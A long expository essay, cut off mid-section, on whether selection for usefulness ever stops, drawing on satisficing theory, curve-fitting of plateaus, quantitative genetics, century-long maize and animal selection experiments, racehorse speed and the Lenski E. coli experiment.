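# Does Selection for Usefulness Ever Stop? Evidence from Breeding, Engineering and Machine Learning

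## What it would mean for improvement to stop

Selection for usefulness means repeatedly keeping the variants of an organism or artefact that serve a human purpose better. Farmers have done this to maize and cattle for thousands of years by choosing which seed to sow and which bulls to breed from. Engineers do it to aircraft and software, and AI developers do it to language models. The gains often shrink as the work goes on, and may eventually stop if the product becomes good enough that people leave it alone. Finding out whether this happens requires evidence about particular crops, machines and programs. It also requires specifying what "stop" means, because people use the word for several different things that look much the same on a chart.

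Simple hand tools are the usual example of a finished product. In *Vegetal and Mineral Memory*, a lecture at the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt, the Italian novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco (2003) grouped the book with the hammer, the knife, the spoon and scissors, which he said nobody has improved since their invention because they are "already alright". He thought the same of the bicycle. He went further in *This Is Not the End of the Book*, a later published conversation: "You cannot make a spoon that is better than a spoon" (reprinted in Popova, 2016, *Umberto Eco on the Future of the Book*). Eco said that designers who try to improve the corkscrew mostly produce things that don't work, and that Philippe Starck's lemon-squeezer is very handsome but lets the pits through.

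The American engineer Henry Petroski (1994) took the other side in *The Evolution of Useful Things*. He argued that new products come from the perceived failures of old ones, and that irritation drives invention more than necessity does. His examples include the table fork's fourth tine and the Phillips-head screw. Petroski wrote that the form of made things is "always subject to change in response to their ...". The graphic designer Paul Rand quoted that line in *Object Lessons*, a 1993 review on paulrand.design, and found the idea both too broad and too narrow.

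Petroski and Eco disagree less than it seems. Petroski's sentence is about change, which need not be improvement; Starck's squeezer is a new form that does the old job worse. Eco first counted the book, with the spoon and the wheel, among the things that nobody can improve once they exist, but a few sentences later he said only that it was very hard to see how anyone could improve it "for its current purposes". He also allowed that its components might evolve and its pages might cease to be paper, and said he would still call it the same thing, so the book could improve a good deal without contradicting him. In the Alexandria lecture he even gave up one of the book's purposes, since he expected hypertext to make printed encyclopaedias obsolete. He still thought nothing had beaten the book for reading in bed, but hypertext was better for looking up facts such as Napoleon's dates.

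Eco also made two separate claims, one about what people want ("already alright") and one about what is possible (the line about the spoon). A spoon could be all right and still leave room for a better one.

### The selection loop

Breeding, engineering and the training of AI models all work by producing variants, testing them against a purpose, keeping the better ones and starting again from those. They differ in where the variants come from and in who or what chooses among them.

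Breeders get variants from the reshuffling of the parents' genes and from occasional mutation. They choose the parents, but they cannot select for a gene that the herd does not carry, and disease, weather and infertility also affect which animals reproduce. Engineers design their variants on purpose and can borrow parts from unrelated machines. Selection also involves more people in engineering, because engineers discard prototypes, regulators refuse some designs, and buyers choose among the rest.

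A language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software uses examples to calculate which small change to each number would lower the prediction error, then makes those changes. The variants are therefore not random, and a fixed formula chooses them. This fast loop sits inside a slower one that looks more like engineering, in which developers train several models, compare them and release the one they prefer.

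A cook buying a spoon can settle for one that is good enough. But a formula for prediction error doesn't specify how low an error is low enough, so the software keeps reducing it until no small change helps or a developer halts the run.

### Four things called stopping

People say that improvement has stopped in at least four situations.

- Nothing better exists. No way of stacking equal spheres fills space more densely than the greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, as the mathematician Thomas Hales proved.
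- Something better exists but costs too much to find or make. Silver conducts electricity better than copper, and builders wire houses with copper.
- Nobody wants more. Hardly anyone will pay extra for a loudspeaker that plays notes too high for human ears.
- Selection has moved to another trait. Airliners cruise at about the speed of the jets of the 1960s, while their makers have gone on cutting fuel consumption.

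A record of the stalled trait isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but they differ in whether and how improvement could resume. No discovery will produce a denser pyramid of oranges. If the price of silver collapsed, house wiring would change quite quickly. A new use, such as experiments on bats, can create demand for a better loudspeaker. The airliner stopped improving only in speed and kept improving in other ways.

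### Satisficing

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of stopping at good enough. Economists of the time assumed a maximiser, a person who can value and rank every possible outcome and pick the option that promises most. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people make these calculations, or could make them, when a choice is at all complex. He did a rough trial with two chess positions, in which eight moves by each player gave about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon could examine fewer than 100 of them by looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position.

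In Simon's simplified rule, an outcome scores 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The chooser decides which outcomes count as satisfactory, looks at the options one after another, and takes the first whose possible outcomes all score 1. Psychologists call the threshold for a satisfactory outcome the aspiration level. Simon's 1956 companion paper introduced the verb "satisfice" for this behaviour.

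Simon's main example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One objection is that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both acceptable by this standard, yet anyone would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to answer the $16,000 offer before knowing whether a better one will come. He also replied that the extra money may matter so little that rating offers only as acceptable or unacceptable fairly approximates the seller's preferences.

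A sufficiency threshold is a level of performance beyond which those who choose no longer value more of it enough to pay for it. Suppose two sellers each accept $16,000, one because she hardly cares about the extra money and the other because no one offers more. Only the first has a sufficiency threshold, since the second still wants more and would take it if it were easy to get. A record of sales would not distinguish them, because both accept the same price.

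Satisficing can look like maximising done badly, and sometimes it is. In an appendix, Simon worked out that a fully informed seller should set today's acceptance price equal to the sum he can expect if he doesn't sell today and sets his later prices optimally. Suppose he gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the last day he must take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should hold out for at least $15,000. Before the second day's offer arrives, he can therefore expect to get $16,250 on average, so he should hold out for at least that much on the first day.

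The calculation needs the odds of every future offer. Simon suggested that a seller who doesn't know them starts high and adjusts as offers come in. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of research and found throughout that satisficing typically does worse than optimising where people know the probabilities, but can do very well where they don't. Breeders and engineers mostly don't know them, since nobody knows the odds on designs that nobody has thought of yet. Simon said in his Nobel Prize lecture that his opponents "believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice", because they judged their own theories by whether they were realistic enough.

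### Why a rising standard has no fixed end

In Simon's model, the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they have trouble finding any. For example, if a buyer wants a laptop battery that lasts five hours and finds that every model in the shop lasts eight, the buyer will ask for eight next time.

That small adjustment undermines the idea that selection ends at "good enough". If the threshold is fixed, performance rises until it reaches the threshold, and buyers then refuse to pay for more. But if each round of improvement raises the standard for the next, nobody can name in advance a level at which selection will end.

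The part of the rule that lowers the standard matters as much as the part that raises it. A buyer whose standard drops whenever the search gets hard will stop where improvement is difficult, which may be well short of what he could use. He will look content to an observer, but this is partly a result of what the shops had, and his standard would start rising again if better options became easier to find. So "nobody wants more" and "more is too hard to find" are not always separate explanations.

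Simon himself called the rule vague. He drew it from common experience and a little psychology, without measurements, and he thought it likely that standards rise and fall at different rates. He also noted that a persistent chooser who fails to find anything satisfactory may widen the search before lowering the standard. According to the encyclopaedia article *Satisficing Behavior*, some economists dislike the whole notion, objecting that a moving target gives no fixed standard of rationality and makes it hard to tell irrationality from learning. A practical form of this objection applies to buyers. If the threshold is defined as the point where they stopped, saying that they stopped because they had enough explains nothing unless somebody has found out what they would pay for more.

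Not every standard rises. Listening to excellent loudspeakers, for example, will not extend a person's hearing into the ultrasonic range. Fixed thresholds are plausible for single traits that the body or the task limits, but much less so for a whole product, because a product has many traits. Simon also allowed for choices involving several traits, in which the chooser sets a level for each and an option passes only if it meets them all. Once every option meets the level for one trait, that trait no longer affects the choice, which then depends on the traits where some options still fail. This is one way selection moves from speed to fuel consumption.

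### Telling a plateau from a slowdown

A plateau is a period in which measured performance does not rise, whatever the cause. In a slowdown, performance still rises, but by less each time. A slowdown with a ceiling can look very similar to one without, as two simple formulas show. In both formulas, w is performance relative to the start and t is time.

The hyperbola is w = 1 + at/(t + b), where a is the total possible gain and b is the time by which half of it has occurred. The curve rises towards its asymptote, 1 + a, but never exceeds it. The power law is w = (1 + bt)^a, where b sets the pace and a, which is between 0 and 1, sets how severely the gains shrink. This curve has no asymptote, so w keeps rising without limit.

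Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fit of each formula to the same data, the competitive fitness of laboratory bacteria over 50,000 generations. For the hyperbola, a is 0.7007 and b is 4,431. For the power law, a is 0.0950 and b is 0.00515. Putting times into the two formulas gives these values:

| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law |
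|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.371 | 1.366 |
| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 20,000 | 1.574 | 1.555 |
| 30,000 | 1.611 | 1.615 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.698 | 2.252 |

Between 5,000 and 30,000 generations, the hyperbola and the power law never differ by more than about 0.03, so a researcher with only those data and ordinary measurement error could defend either. By a million generations, the hyperbola has almost reached its ceiling of 1.7007, while the power law is still rising by nearly 7 per cent each time the number of generations doubles.

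Gains shrink towards zero on both curves, so shrinking gains are not evidence of a ceiling. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how fast they shrink. On the hyperbola, the rate of gain eventually falls as 1/t², so the total gain is finite. On this power law, the rate falls roughly as 1/t^0.9, so the total grows without limit.

Lenski and Wiser's group compared the formulas by fitting them to the early data and checking them against the later data. The hyperbola predicted too little improvement each time. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, the bacteria gained 5.1 per cent, while the hyperbola predicted 1.3 per cent and the power law 3.9. This is good evidence against this hyperbola, but it does not exclude every curve with a ceiling, since one with a higher ceiling and a slower approach might fit as well. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014),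 a study of the same experiment, reports that a slowing curve alone gives little power to decide between rival models of what slows it.

Noise can also make a slowdown look like a plateau. The power law implies a gain of 1.7 per cent between 50,000 and 60,000 generations, but repeat measurements of that change in a single population varied by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 competitions to detect the gain, and with only a handful they could easily have reported that the bacteria had stopped improving.

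Some measures level off even when the thing they measure keeps improving. One is the percentage of questions answered correctly, which many tests of language models use. If a program starts with one right answer for each wrong one, and its odds of answering correctly double every year, its scores will be 50, 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97 per cent. The yearly gain falls from 17 points to 3, so on a chart the program appears to be nearing its limit, even though its odds have doubled every year.

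Biologists meet the same problem when a mutant strain takes over a mixed culture. Its share of the population levels off near 100 per cent, even if its advantage over the other strain never changes. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recommend plotting log(x/(1 − x)) instead of the share x, which turns the usual S-shaped curve into a nearly straight line. The same transformation would straighten the imaginary program's scores. But if every answer on a test is right, the expression is infinite and only harder questions will help.

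Measures without a ceiling can also mislead. Fink and Manhart simulated yeast mutants competing with their parent strain and scored each mutant's advantage in two accepted ways, per growth cycle and per generation. The two scores agreed closely overall but ranked some mutants very differently, so two laboratories that kept the best mutants could keep different ones if they used different scores.

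## Whether breeders run out of variation

Breeders can select only for genes that their plants or animals carry. If selection used up the useful differences and mutation added no new ones, improvement would stop, even if people wanted more. Geneticists have calculated how quickly this should happen, and several breeding experiments have run for about 100 generations, long enough to test the prediction.

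### The breeder's equation

The theory starts from one generation and a simple formula, which geneticists call the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the group they came from. The response is how far the average of their offspring exceeds that same group average. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from additive genetic differences, in which each copy of a gene variant adds a fixed amount regardless of the animal's other genes.

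Suppose a flock of sheep averages 4 kilograms of wool, the farmer breeds from sheep that average 5, and the heritability is 0.3. The selection differential is 1 kilogram, so the response is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 kilograms, and the next generation should average 4.3. The other 0.7 kilograms of the parents' advantage came from good pasture, luck and combinations of genes that they don't pass on intact. If the heritability were zero, the next generation would average 4 kilograms however strictly the farmer selected.

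The geneticist William Hill (2010) pointed out in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* that the equation strictly predicts only the first generation, because selection then changes how common each gene variant is, and so how much variation remains. Once every sheep carries the better variant of a gene, for example, that gene no longer makes any sheep better than another. Variation is also lost by chance, through genetic drift. Each parent passes on only half its genes to each offspring, so a small breeding group can lose a good variant by accident. Drift removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the variation in each generation, where N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate as the real one. With N at 20, drift removes 2.5 per cent per generation.

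### Robertson's limit

Alan Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, calculated the limit that drift sets on selection from the variation present at the start. He assumed that genes act additively and that selection on any single gene is weak. Drift then causes most of the loss of variation, and the response to selection shrinks in proportion. In a population of effective size N, if the first generation gains 1 unit, the second gains 1 − 1/(2N), the third gains (1 − 1/(2N))², and so on. These gains add up to 2N units, so a population with an effective size of 20 can gain at most 40 times what it gained in the first generation. Half of the total arrives within about 1.4N generations, or 28 generations in this example.

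The figure of 2N holds only for that case. A rare additive variant under strong selection can yield nearly 4N times its first-generation gain, because the variation at that gene grows as the variant becomes more common. A rare recessive, which affects an animal only when both parents pass it on, contributes almost nothing at first and much more later. Robertson's formula for weakly selected recessives is 2N(1 + q)/(3q), where q is the starting frequency, which gives 14N for a variant that starts at 5 per cent. Common variants with large effects yield less than 2N times their first-generation gain, because selection quickly spreads them to every animal.

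Robertson's theory implies that breeders have to trade faster early gains against a larger eventual total. Suppose a breeder measures 100 animals per generation and the effective population size equals the number of parents. The best 20 will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 50 about 0.8. Breeding from 20 gives nearly twice the gain in the first generation. But the eventual total is proportional to the number of parents multiplied by their average superiority, which is 28 for the best 20 and 40 for the best 50. Robertson found that the total gain is largest when the breeder keeps half the animals as parents.

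Few breeders can wait that long. *Optimal cross selection for long-term genetic gain in two-part programs*, a comparison of plant-breeding schemes over 20 years, found the highest gain at an effective population size of about 10. A breeder with competitors therefore has a reason to use up variation faster than is optimal under Robertson's theory.

A brief fall in population size can also lower the limit permanently. Robertson calculated that if a large population is reduced to a single breeding pair for one generation, 60 per cent of the possible advance remains when the useful variants each started at a frequency of 50 per cent. When they started at 5 per cent, only 14 per cent remains, because the two parents probably don't carry any given one.

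### What mutation adds

Robertson counted only the variation present at the start. Most geneticists at the time left out new mutations because each is rare, but a trait that depends on hundreds of genes can be changed by mutations in many places. In *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, Hill (1982) calculated how much new mutations would contribute to the response to selection.

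Mutation adds a roughly constant amount of genetic variance, Vm, in each generation, while drift removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the existing additive variance, where N is the effective population size. The two balance when the additive variance equals 2N × Vm. In his 2010 review, Hill put typical estimates of Vm at about 0.1 per cent of the environmental variance. A population with an effective size of 30 would then settle at an additive variance of 2 × 30 × 0.001, or 0.06 of the environmental variance, giving a heritability of 0.06/1.06, or a little under 6 per cent. An effective size of 250 would sustain a heritability of one third.

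Six per cent is low, but selection can use it in every generation. If a breeder with that population of 30 keeps choosing the best fifth, Hill's 1982 formula gives a steady gain of about 0.08 standard deviations per generation. After 100 generations the average would be about 8 standard deviations higher, well outside the starting population's range. The gain builds up slowly because each new mutation begins as a single copy. Hill found that mutations would matter little for the first 20 or so generations and might then contribute enough to prevent any plateau.

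In 1982 the evidence on mutational variance came almost entirely from the bristles of fruit flies. A more direct test starts with highly inbred animals, which have almost no genetic differences to select. Hill's later review, *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals*, described a very small experiment of this kind on the body weight of mice. After 50 generations, the lines selected for high and low weight differed by about 20 per cent of the average. That is much less than breeders get from a varied starting population, but Robertson's theory alone would predict almost no difference.

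The balance formula still predicts too much variation to serve as a general rule. It assumes that new mutations do no harm, but many do. Hill noted that heritability in real populations doesn't track population size as closely as the formula implies.

### A century of maize

The longest test began in 1896 at the University of Illinois, where C. G. Hopkins started four lines from Burr's White, an open-pollinated maize variety. He and his successors selected one line each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernels. They analysed individual ears, planted seed from about one in five (12 of 60 in later years), and brought in no maize from outside (Dudley, 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

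The maize variety Burr's White had about 4.7 per cent oil and about 10.9 per cent protein. After 100 generations of selection, the high-oil line bred from it had 22.4 per cent oil, and the high-protein line had 26.9 per cent protein. By generation 61, each line had already passed every unselected strain of maize in the trait it was selected for.

Oil rose by 0.22 percentage points per generation in the first nine generations and was still rising by 0.16 in generations 59 to 100. Heritability, as Dudley calculated it from the response, fell from 0.50 in the early period to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88, but a larger selection differential made up for much of the fall. The selection differential is the amount by which the chosen ears beat the average, and the breeder's equation gives it as the gain divided by heritability. It rose from about 0.44 points at the start to about 2 points later.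 The ears had come to differ more from one another, so choosing one ear in five, as before, gave more extreme parents. They differed more partly because a line with 20 per cent oil has room for larger differences than a line with 5. The yearly gain fell from nearly 5 per cent of the oil already present to under 1 per cent.

Dudley reports no progress in either of the low lines after generation 76. The low-oil line had almost no oil left to lose, and *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, a review of crop breeding, attributes the halt to the difficulty of measuring such small amounts. The low-protein line levelled off at about 5 per cent, which Hill presumed to be near the minimum a seed needs to grow.

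A stalled line may have exhausted its variation or run into some other obstacle, and breeders can find out which by selecting in the opposite direction. After 48 generations the Illinois group did this with part of each line. Oil and protein content began to fall in the reversed high lines and eventually rose in the reversed low lines, although the low-oil line made little progress in its first two generations. Seven generations later the group switched the reversed high-oil line back to selection for high oil, and its oil content rose again. So 48 generations of strict selection had left plenty of variation. The reversal came well before the low lines stopped responding, so it doesn't prove that they had variation left at the end. But when breeders measured genetic variance directly in generation 65, they still found some in all four lines, though less in the low ones.

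The high-oil line also gained more than Robertson's simple rule allows. Dudley gives inbreeding coefficients above 0.8 for every line by generation 70, so drift should have removed more than 80 per cent of the original variation. This corresponds to an effective population size of at most about 22. The limit would then be twice that number, or 44, times the early gain of 0.22 points, which is about 9.7 points. The line gained 17.7 points and was still rising. The calculation is rough, but the gap is too large for rounding to explain.

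### Why the oil kept rising

Dudley discusses four explanations. His own, from 1977, is that oil content depends on many genes and that the favourable variants were fairly uncommon in Burr's White. Most of the original plants would have carried only a few of these variants, so selection could keep combining more of them for a very long time. From the response up to generation 76, he estimated that 54 genes or blocks of genes separated the high-oil and low-oil lines. By generation 90 the high line had moved further and the estimate rose to 69, while the estimated starting frequency of the favourable variants fell from 0.25 to 0.22, and later to 0.20.

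Those estimates come from the response they are meant to explain, so they can fit almost any amount of progress. Genetic mapping independently confirms that many genes are involved. Researchers crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines, let the descendants mate at random for ten generations to break up blocks of neighbouring genes, and looked for stretches of DNA associated with oil content. According to Hill's 2010 review, they found about 50, none of which accounted for more than about 0.3 percentage points of a 17-point difference. Having many genes doesn't fully explain the line's progress, however. For additive variants that start at a frequency of 0.2, Robertson's formula raises the limit only from 44 to about 50 times the first generation's gain, and the line had already reached about 80 times that gain.

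A second explanation is gene interaction, or epistasis. A variant that does nothing in ordinary maize may raise oil content once selection has changed other genes, so selection can expose variation that had no effect at the start. When breeders crossed the high-oil line with the low-oil line, the offspring had less oil than the average of the two parents. Dominant variants for low oil would also explain this result, but not why crosses between the high-oil line and its reversed branch had more oil than their parents' average. Dudley considers interaction consistent with both results, but the mapping study found that the genes acted almost additively in both the pure lines and the crosses.

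The Illinois group also changed the plants' environment by adding nitrogen fertiliser from generation 53. The gain in the high-protein line then rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points per generation, and its heritability rose from 0.07 to 0.12. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, so variants for very high protein may have had no visible effect in poorer soil. The fertiliser let breeders select on existing genetic differences that had been hidden.

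The last candidate is mutation, which Hill favoured. He argued that drift in such small populations would have removed much of the original variation, so later gains must increasingly have come from mutations that arose after selection began. He conceded that direct evidence was lacking. He thought gene interaction could not replace mutation as a general explanation, because it needs existing genetic differences and so can't account for the response of inbred mice. In a 2007 paper, Dudley had already criticised two earlier advocates of mutation, the geneticists Walsh and Keightley, for not considering how interactions might affect the response.

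Studies of other species provide some of the evidence missing for maize. *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* examined 53 generations of chickens selected for high weight in Virginia. Most of the continued response probably came from variants present at the start, but the pattern was also consistent with a new large-effect mutation appearing between generations 40 and 45. In flour beetles selected for heavier pupae, the pupae were still getting heavier after 130 generations, and *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* gives new mutations as the best explanation for the variation that remained.

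The explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the maize results alone how much each contributed to the gain, but they have different consequences for the future. The supplies of uncommon variants and of hidden ones released by interactions are finite, even if both are far larger than early breeders supposed. Each improvement to the environment gives a boost. Only mutation supplies new variation indefinitely, and it supplies more to a large population than to a small one.

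### Quail, mice and flies

Several animal experiments have run for about as many generations as the maize experiment. Hill's review describes quail that breeders selected for weight at four weeks of age, on two different diets, for 97 generations. After about 20 generations, weight rose in almost a straight line. Mice at Dummerstorf in Germany, with an effective population size of about 60, grew heavier for 100 generations. Their gains slowed slightly, as if weight were approaching a plateau, but it had not reached one.

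Litter size is harder to improve, because its heritability is low and inbreeding makes litters smaller. In a 122-generation experiment, selection raised the average mouse litter from about 10 live young to about 20, and litter size was still rising slightly in the last 20 generations. This is weaker evidence than the maize on whether variation runs out, because the breeders brought in animals from other selected lines during the experiment.

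Some lines have stalled much sooner. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* describes fruit flies that researchers bred for 35 generations, selecting some for resistance to alcohol vapour and others for sensitivity to it. By generation 25, the resistant flies withstood the vapour for more than 17 minutes and the sensitive ones for less than 3, compared with 7 to 9 minutes for unselected flies. Selection produced almost no further change in the last ten generations.

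A line can stop responding to selection while it still has useful genetic variation. One of the quail lines stopped getting heavier from one generation to the next after about 25 generations, but *Selection limits*, a page on the Dutch educational site Groen Kennisnet, reports that the gains resumed when the birds got better feed. The page uses the term "selection limit" only for halts that a change of environment cannot lift. By that standard the quail had only reached a plateau, because the halt was due to a lack of nutrients rather than a lack of useful genes.

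Natural selection can also cancel the effect of the breeder's selection. Chickens selected for low weight shrank for about 25 generations and then stopped. The smallest birds may have been unable to reproduce, and Hill mentions that some birds in the low-weight lines were anorexic. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* compares its mice with lines selected for nest-building and wheel-running, which stalled after 20 to 25 generations, possibly because natural selection opposed further change. The Longshanks mice came from a similar starting population, and researchers selected them for longer shin bones with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation. They were still responding steadily at generation 17. Their effective population size was 46, so Robertson's limit is about 90 generations' worth of gain.

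In an experiment by the geneticist B. H. Yoo, published in 1980, fruit flies selected for more bristles on the abdomen were still gaining bristles after 80 generations. When selection stopped, the bristle count fell sharply. Some of the variants that added bristles also made the flies less fit, and only constant selection had kept them common. The Dummerstorf mice lost some of their gains too. When gains depend on selection in this way, a breeder who stops selecting because the animals seem good enough may find that they get worse.

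Farm animals have larger populations than these laboratory lines, and breeders select them harder. Hill found little sign that their usable variation was running out, citing a rise in heritability for dairy cattle from about 25 per cent in the 1950s to 35 per cent or more. Better records and statistics explain some of this rise. However, *Recent population history in Swedish cattle breeds* (2026) found large falls in effective population size over the past century, and the same has happened in the international commercial breeds. Even if breeders keep effective population sizes at their present level, variation will go on declining for hundreds of generations, and it is not yet known how much this will slow improvement.

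### Have racehorses reached a limit?

Thoroughbreds look like the best example of a population that has run out of variation. Breeders have selected them for racing for about three centuries, with a great deal of money at stake, yet winning times have barely changed for decades. Hill plotted the winning times of the Kentucky Derby and saw little obvious change after about 1950. When he wrote in 2008, the race record still dated from 1973. Winning times in the English Greyhound Derby show a similar pattern, although that race changed track and was run over a longer distance for ten years.

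Several researchers took the flat times as evidence of a limit, as Sharman and Wilson (2015) recount in *Racehorses are getting faster*. In a 2008 study of the three most prestigious American races, Mark Denny found no increase in winning speed since the early 1970s and concluded that horses would soon reach their maximum speed. A 2012 study of the best performances worldwide reached the same conclusion.

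Hill said he did not know why racehorses had stopped getting faster, and he found a weakness in every explanation he considered. Selection seemed strong enough, because successful racehorses get the best mates. The breed descends from few founders, but two centuries of mutation should have added enough variation to make up for that. Horses may have reached a physiological limit, but cheetahs run faster, and physiology itself depends on genes. He leaned towards the idea that every new mutation makes a horse slower, perhaps because breeders reject odd-looking horses before they can race, though he called this explanation weak too.

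Part of the puzzle disappeared when Sharman and Wilson looked at more races. Earlier studies had used the winning times of a few famous events over middle and long distances, without adjusting for the softness of the ground. Sharman and Wilson collected 616,084 times from flat races in Great Britain, together with older records back to 1850, and adjusted for ground, course, distance, number of runners and the age and sex of the horse. These are their estimates for winners of elite races:

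| Distance | Total gain in speed, 1850–2012 | Gain per year, 1997–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 furlongs (1.2 km) | 12.9% | 0.110% |
| 10 furlongs (2.0 km) | 10.6% | 0.020% |
| 17 furlongs (3.4 km) | 9.7% | −0.009% |

Sprinters were improving faster than their long-run average rate. Over 15 years, the predicted winning time for six furlongs fell from 72.92 to 71.74 seconds. That is a difference of more than seven horse lengths, while the typical winning margin was 1.28 lengths. The elite long-distance winners had stopped improving, and the middle-distance winners had nearly stopped.

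Race times alone are not enough to determine whether breeding made horses faster. Speeds rose quickly between the late 1800s and 1910, when jockeys were adopting a new riding posture, then changed little until about 1975. Training, feeding and veterinary care have also improved. But horses carried more weight in 2012 than in 1997, which may have slowed them and hidden some genetic progress.

Sharman and Wilson (2023), in *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses*, used pedigrees to separate genetic from other effects on speed. They used 692,534 race records from 76,960 horses to estimate each horse's breeding value, the effect on speed that it would pass on to its offspring. Average breeding values rose at every distance by more than genetic drift could explain. The genetic gain was about 0.05 per cent per year in sprints, 0.04 over middle distances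 and 0.006 over long ones. By comparison, commercial broiler chickens gained over 2 per cent per year in body weight during the 1990s.

The Kentucky Derby is a middle-distance race that lasts about two minutes. At the British rate of improvement, breeding would cut the winning time by roughly a twentieth of a second each year, and differences in ground, weather and tactics could easily hide a gain that small for decades.

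The breeder's equation suggests two reasons for the slow pace. One is low heritability, which Sharman and Wilson put at 0.124 for sprints, 0.122 for middle distances and 0.074 for long races. Earlier studies had reported values as high as 0.76, but well-bred horses tend to go to the best trainers, and an analysis that doesn't account for this can mistake the trainers' effect for a genetic one. When Sharman and Wilson left trainers out of their sprint model, their heritability estimate nearly doubled, to 0.244.

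The other reason is that breeders select for speed less strictly than their reputation suggests. Sharman and Wilson used the observed gain to estimate the share of horses that breeders would have had to keep if they were choosing on speed alone. The share was about 28 per cent for sprints, over 40 per cent for middle distances and over 80 per cent for long distances. They stress that these figures depend on strong assumptions, but there are good reasons to expect weak selection. Owners want foals that sell well as well as horses that win races, and a fashionable pedigree can raise a foal's price regardless of its genetic quality. The rules of the sport forbid artificial insemination, which limits how many foals a stallion can sire each year, and a mating with a leading stallion can cost more than £100,000. Breeders have also been slow to adopt the statistical methods that cattle and poultry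 breeders rely on. And a Thoroughbred generation lasts more than nine years, so any gain comes slowly.

Lost variation could still be part of the explanation. The Thoroughbred studbook has been effectively closed since 1791, and more than 80 per cent of the breed's genes trace to 31 founders. Asadollahpour Nanaei, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic change and selection patterns in thoroughbred racing horses*, sequenced the genome of Phar Lap, an Australian champion who died in 1932, and compared it with modern horses. They estimate that the effective population size has fallen about sixfold since around 1925, to a median of 58, in a breed of some 500,000 animals. But the fall could be anything from twofold to nearly sixteenfold, an earlier study put the worldwide effective population size at 330, and only two Thoroughbred genomes in the comparison date from before 1965.

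Even if the effective population size is 58, drift has had little time to remove variation. A population of that size loses 1/116 of its variation per generation, or about 11 per cent over the 13 generations since 1925, and the loss should have been slower while the population was larger. Phar Lap and the other early horse had considerably more genetic diversity than modern ones, but two animals are too few to measure the decline. At an effective size of 58, mutation could eventually sustain a heritability of about 10 per cent, which is close to what Sharman and Wilson measured for sprinters. Inbreeding may do more harm in another way, since horses that inherit long identical stretches of DNA from both parents are less likely to race at all.

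The claim that sprint speed has reached a limit is wrong, because heritable variation remains and the horses have been responding to selection. Weak selection, low heritability and long generations explain the slow progress better than exhausted variation does. Long-distance speed is harder to judge. A physiological ceiling could explain the flat elite times, but so could breeders' shift towards sprinters, because the genes for sprinting and staying overlap only partly (the genetic correlation is 0.47). The Illinois group could settle such questions by planting another field of maize, but Thoroughbreds would need several generations of strict breeding for speed over two miles. That would take about 30 years and produce horses that the market currently doesn't favour.

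## Why each further improvement is harder to find

Useful variation can last indefinitely and still become harder to find. Suppose an engineer tries out designs at random and keeps the best so far. Each of the first n designs is equally likely to be the best of them, so the chance that the nth beats all the earlier ones is 1/n, or one in a thousand for the thousandth design. The expected number of record-setting designs is the sum of these chances, which is about 7.5 for the first thousand tries and 14.4 for the first million. The last 999,000 tries therefore produce fewer improvements, on average, than the first thousand. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so there is always another improvement to come.

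The improvements also get smaller. If the costs of new designs are spread evenly between $0 and $100, half of all tries will beat a design that costs $50, and those that do will save $25 on average. Once the best design costs $10, only one try in ten beats it, and the average saving from a success is $5. The cost has fallen fivefold, but the average saving per try, counting failures, has fallen 25-fold, from $12.50 to 50 cents. Improvements never stop in this example, but together they can't save more than $100.

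Mutation alters an existing design, as most engineers do. The geneticist Ronald Fisher (1930), in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, represented an organism as a point some distance from the best possible form, and a mutation as a step in a random direction. A step longer than twice that distance always leaves the organism farther from the best form, while a very short step brings it closer almost half the time. As the organism approaches the best form, large steps stop helping and only small ones can improve it.

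### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest laboratory record of this slowdown comes from bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, started 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. The bacteria compete for sugar, and nobody breeds them for a purpose. Their environment has stayed almost constant for decades, so their progress can't be due to better feed or a change in the experimenters' goals.

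Every day, someone moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (Baake, González Casanova and colleagues, 2018) puts the daily sample at about 5 million cells. The cells multiply 100-fold before the glucose runs out, so they go through about 6.6 doublings, or generations, a day. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive, so evolved bacteria can compete directly against their ancestor.

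To measure fitness, researchers mix the two strains in one flask and count both before and after they grow. A harmless genetic marker turns the colonies of one strain red and those of the other white. The formula is:

relative fitness = ln(evolved cells after ÷ before) / ln(ancestral cells after ÷ before)

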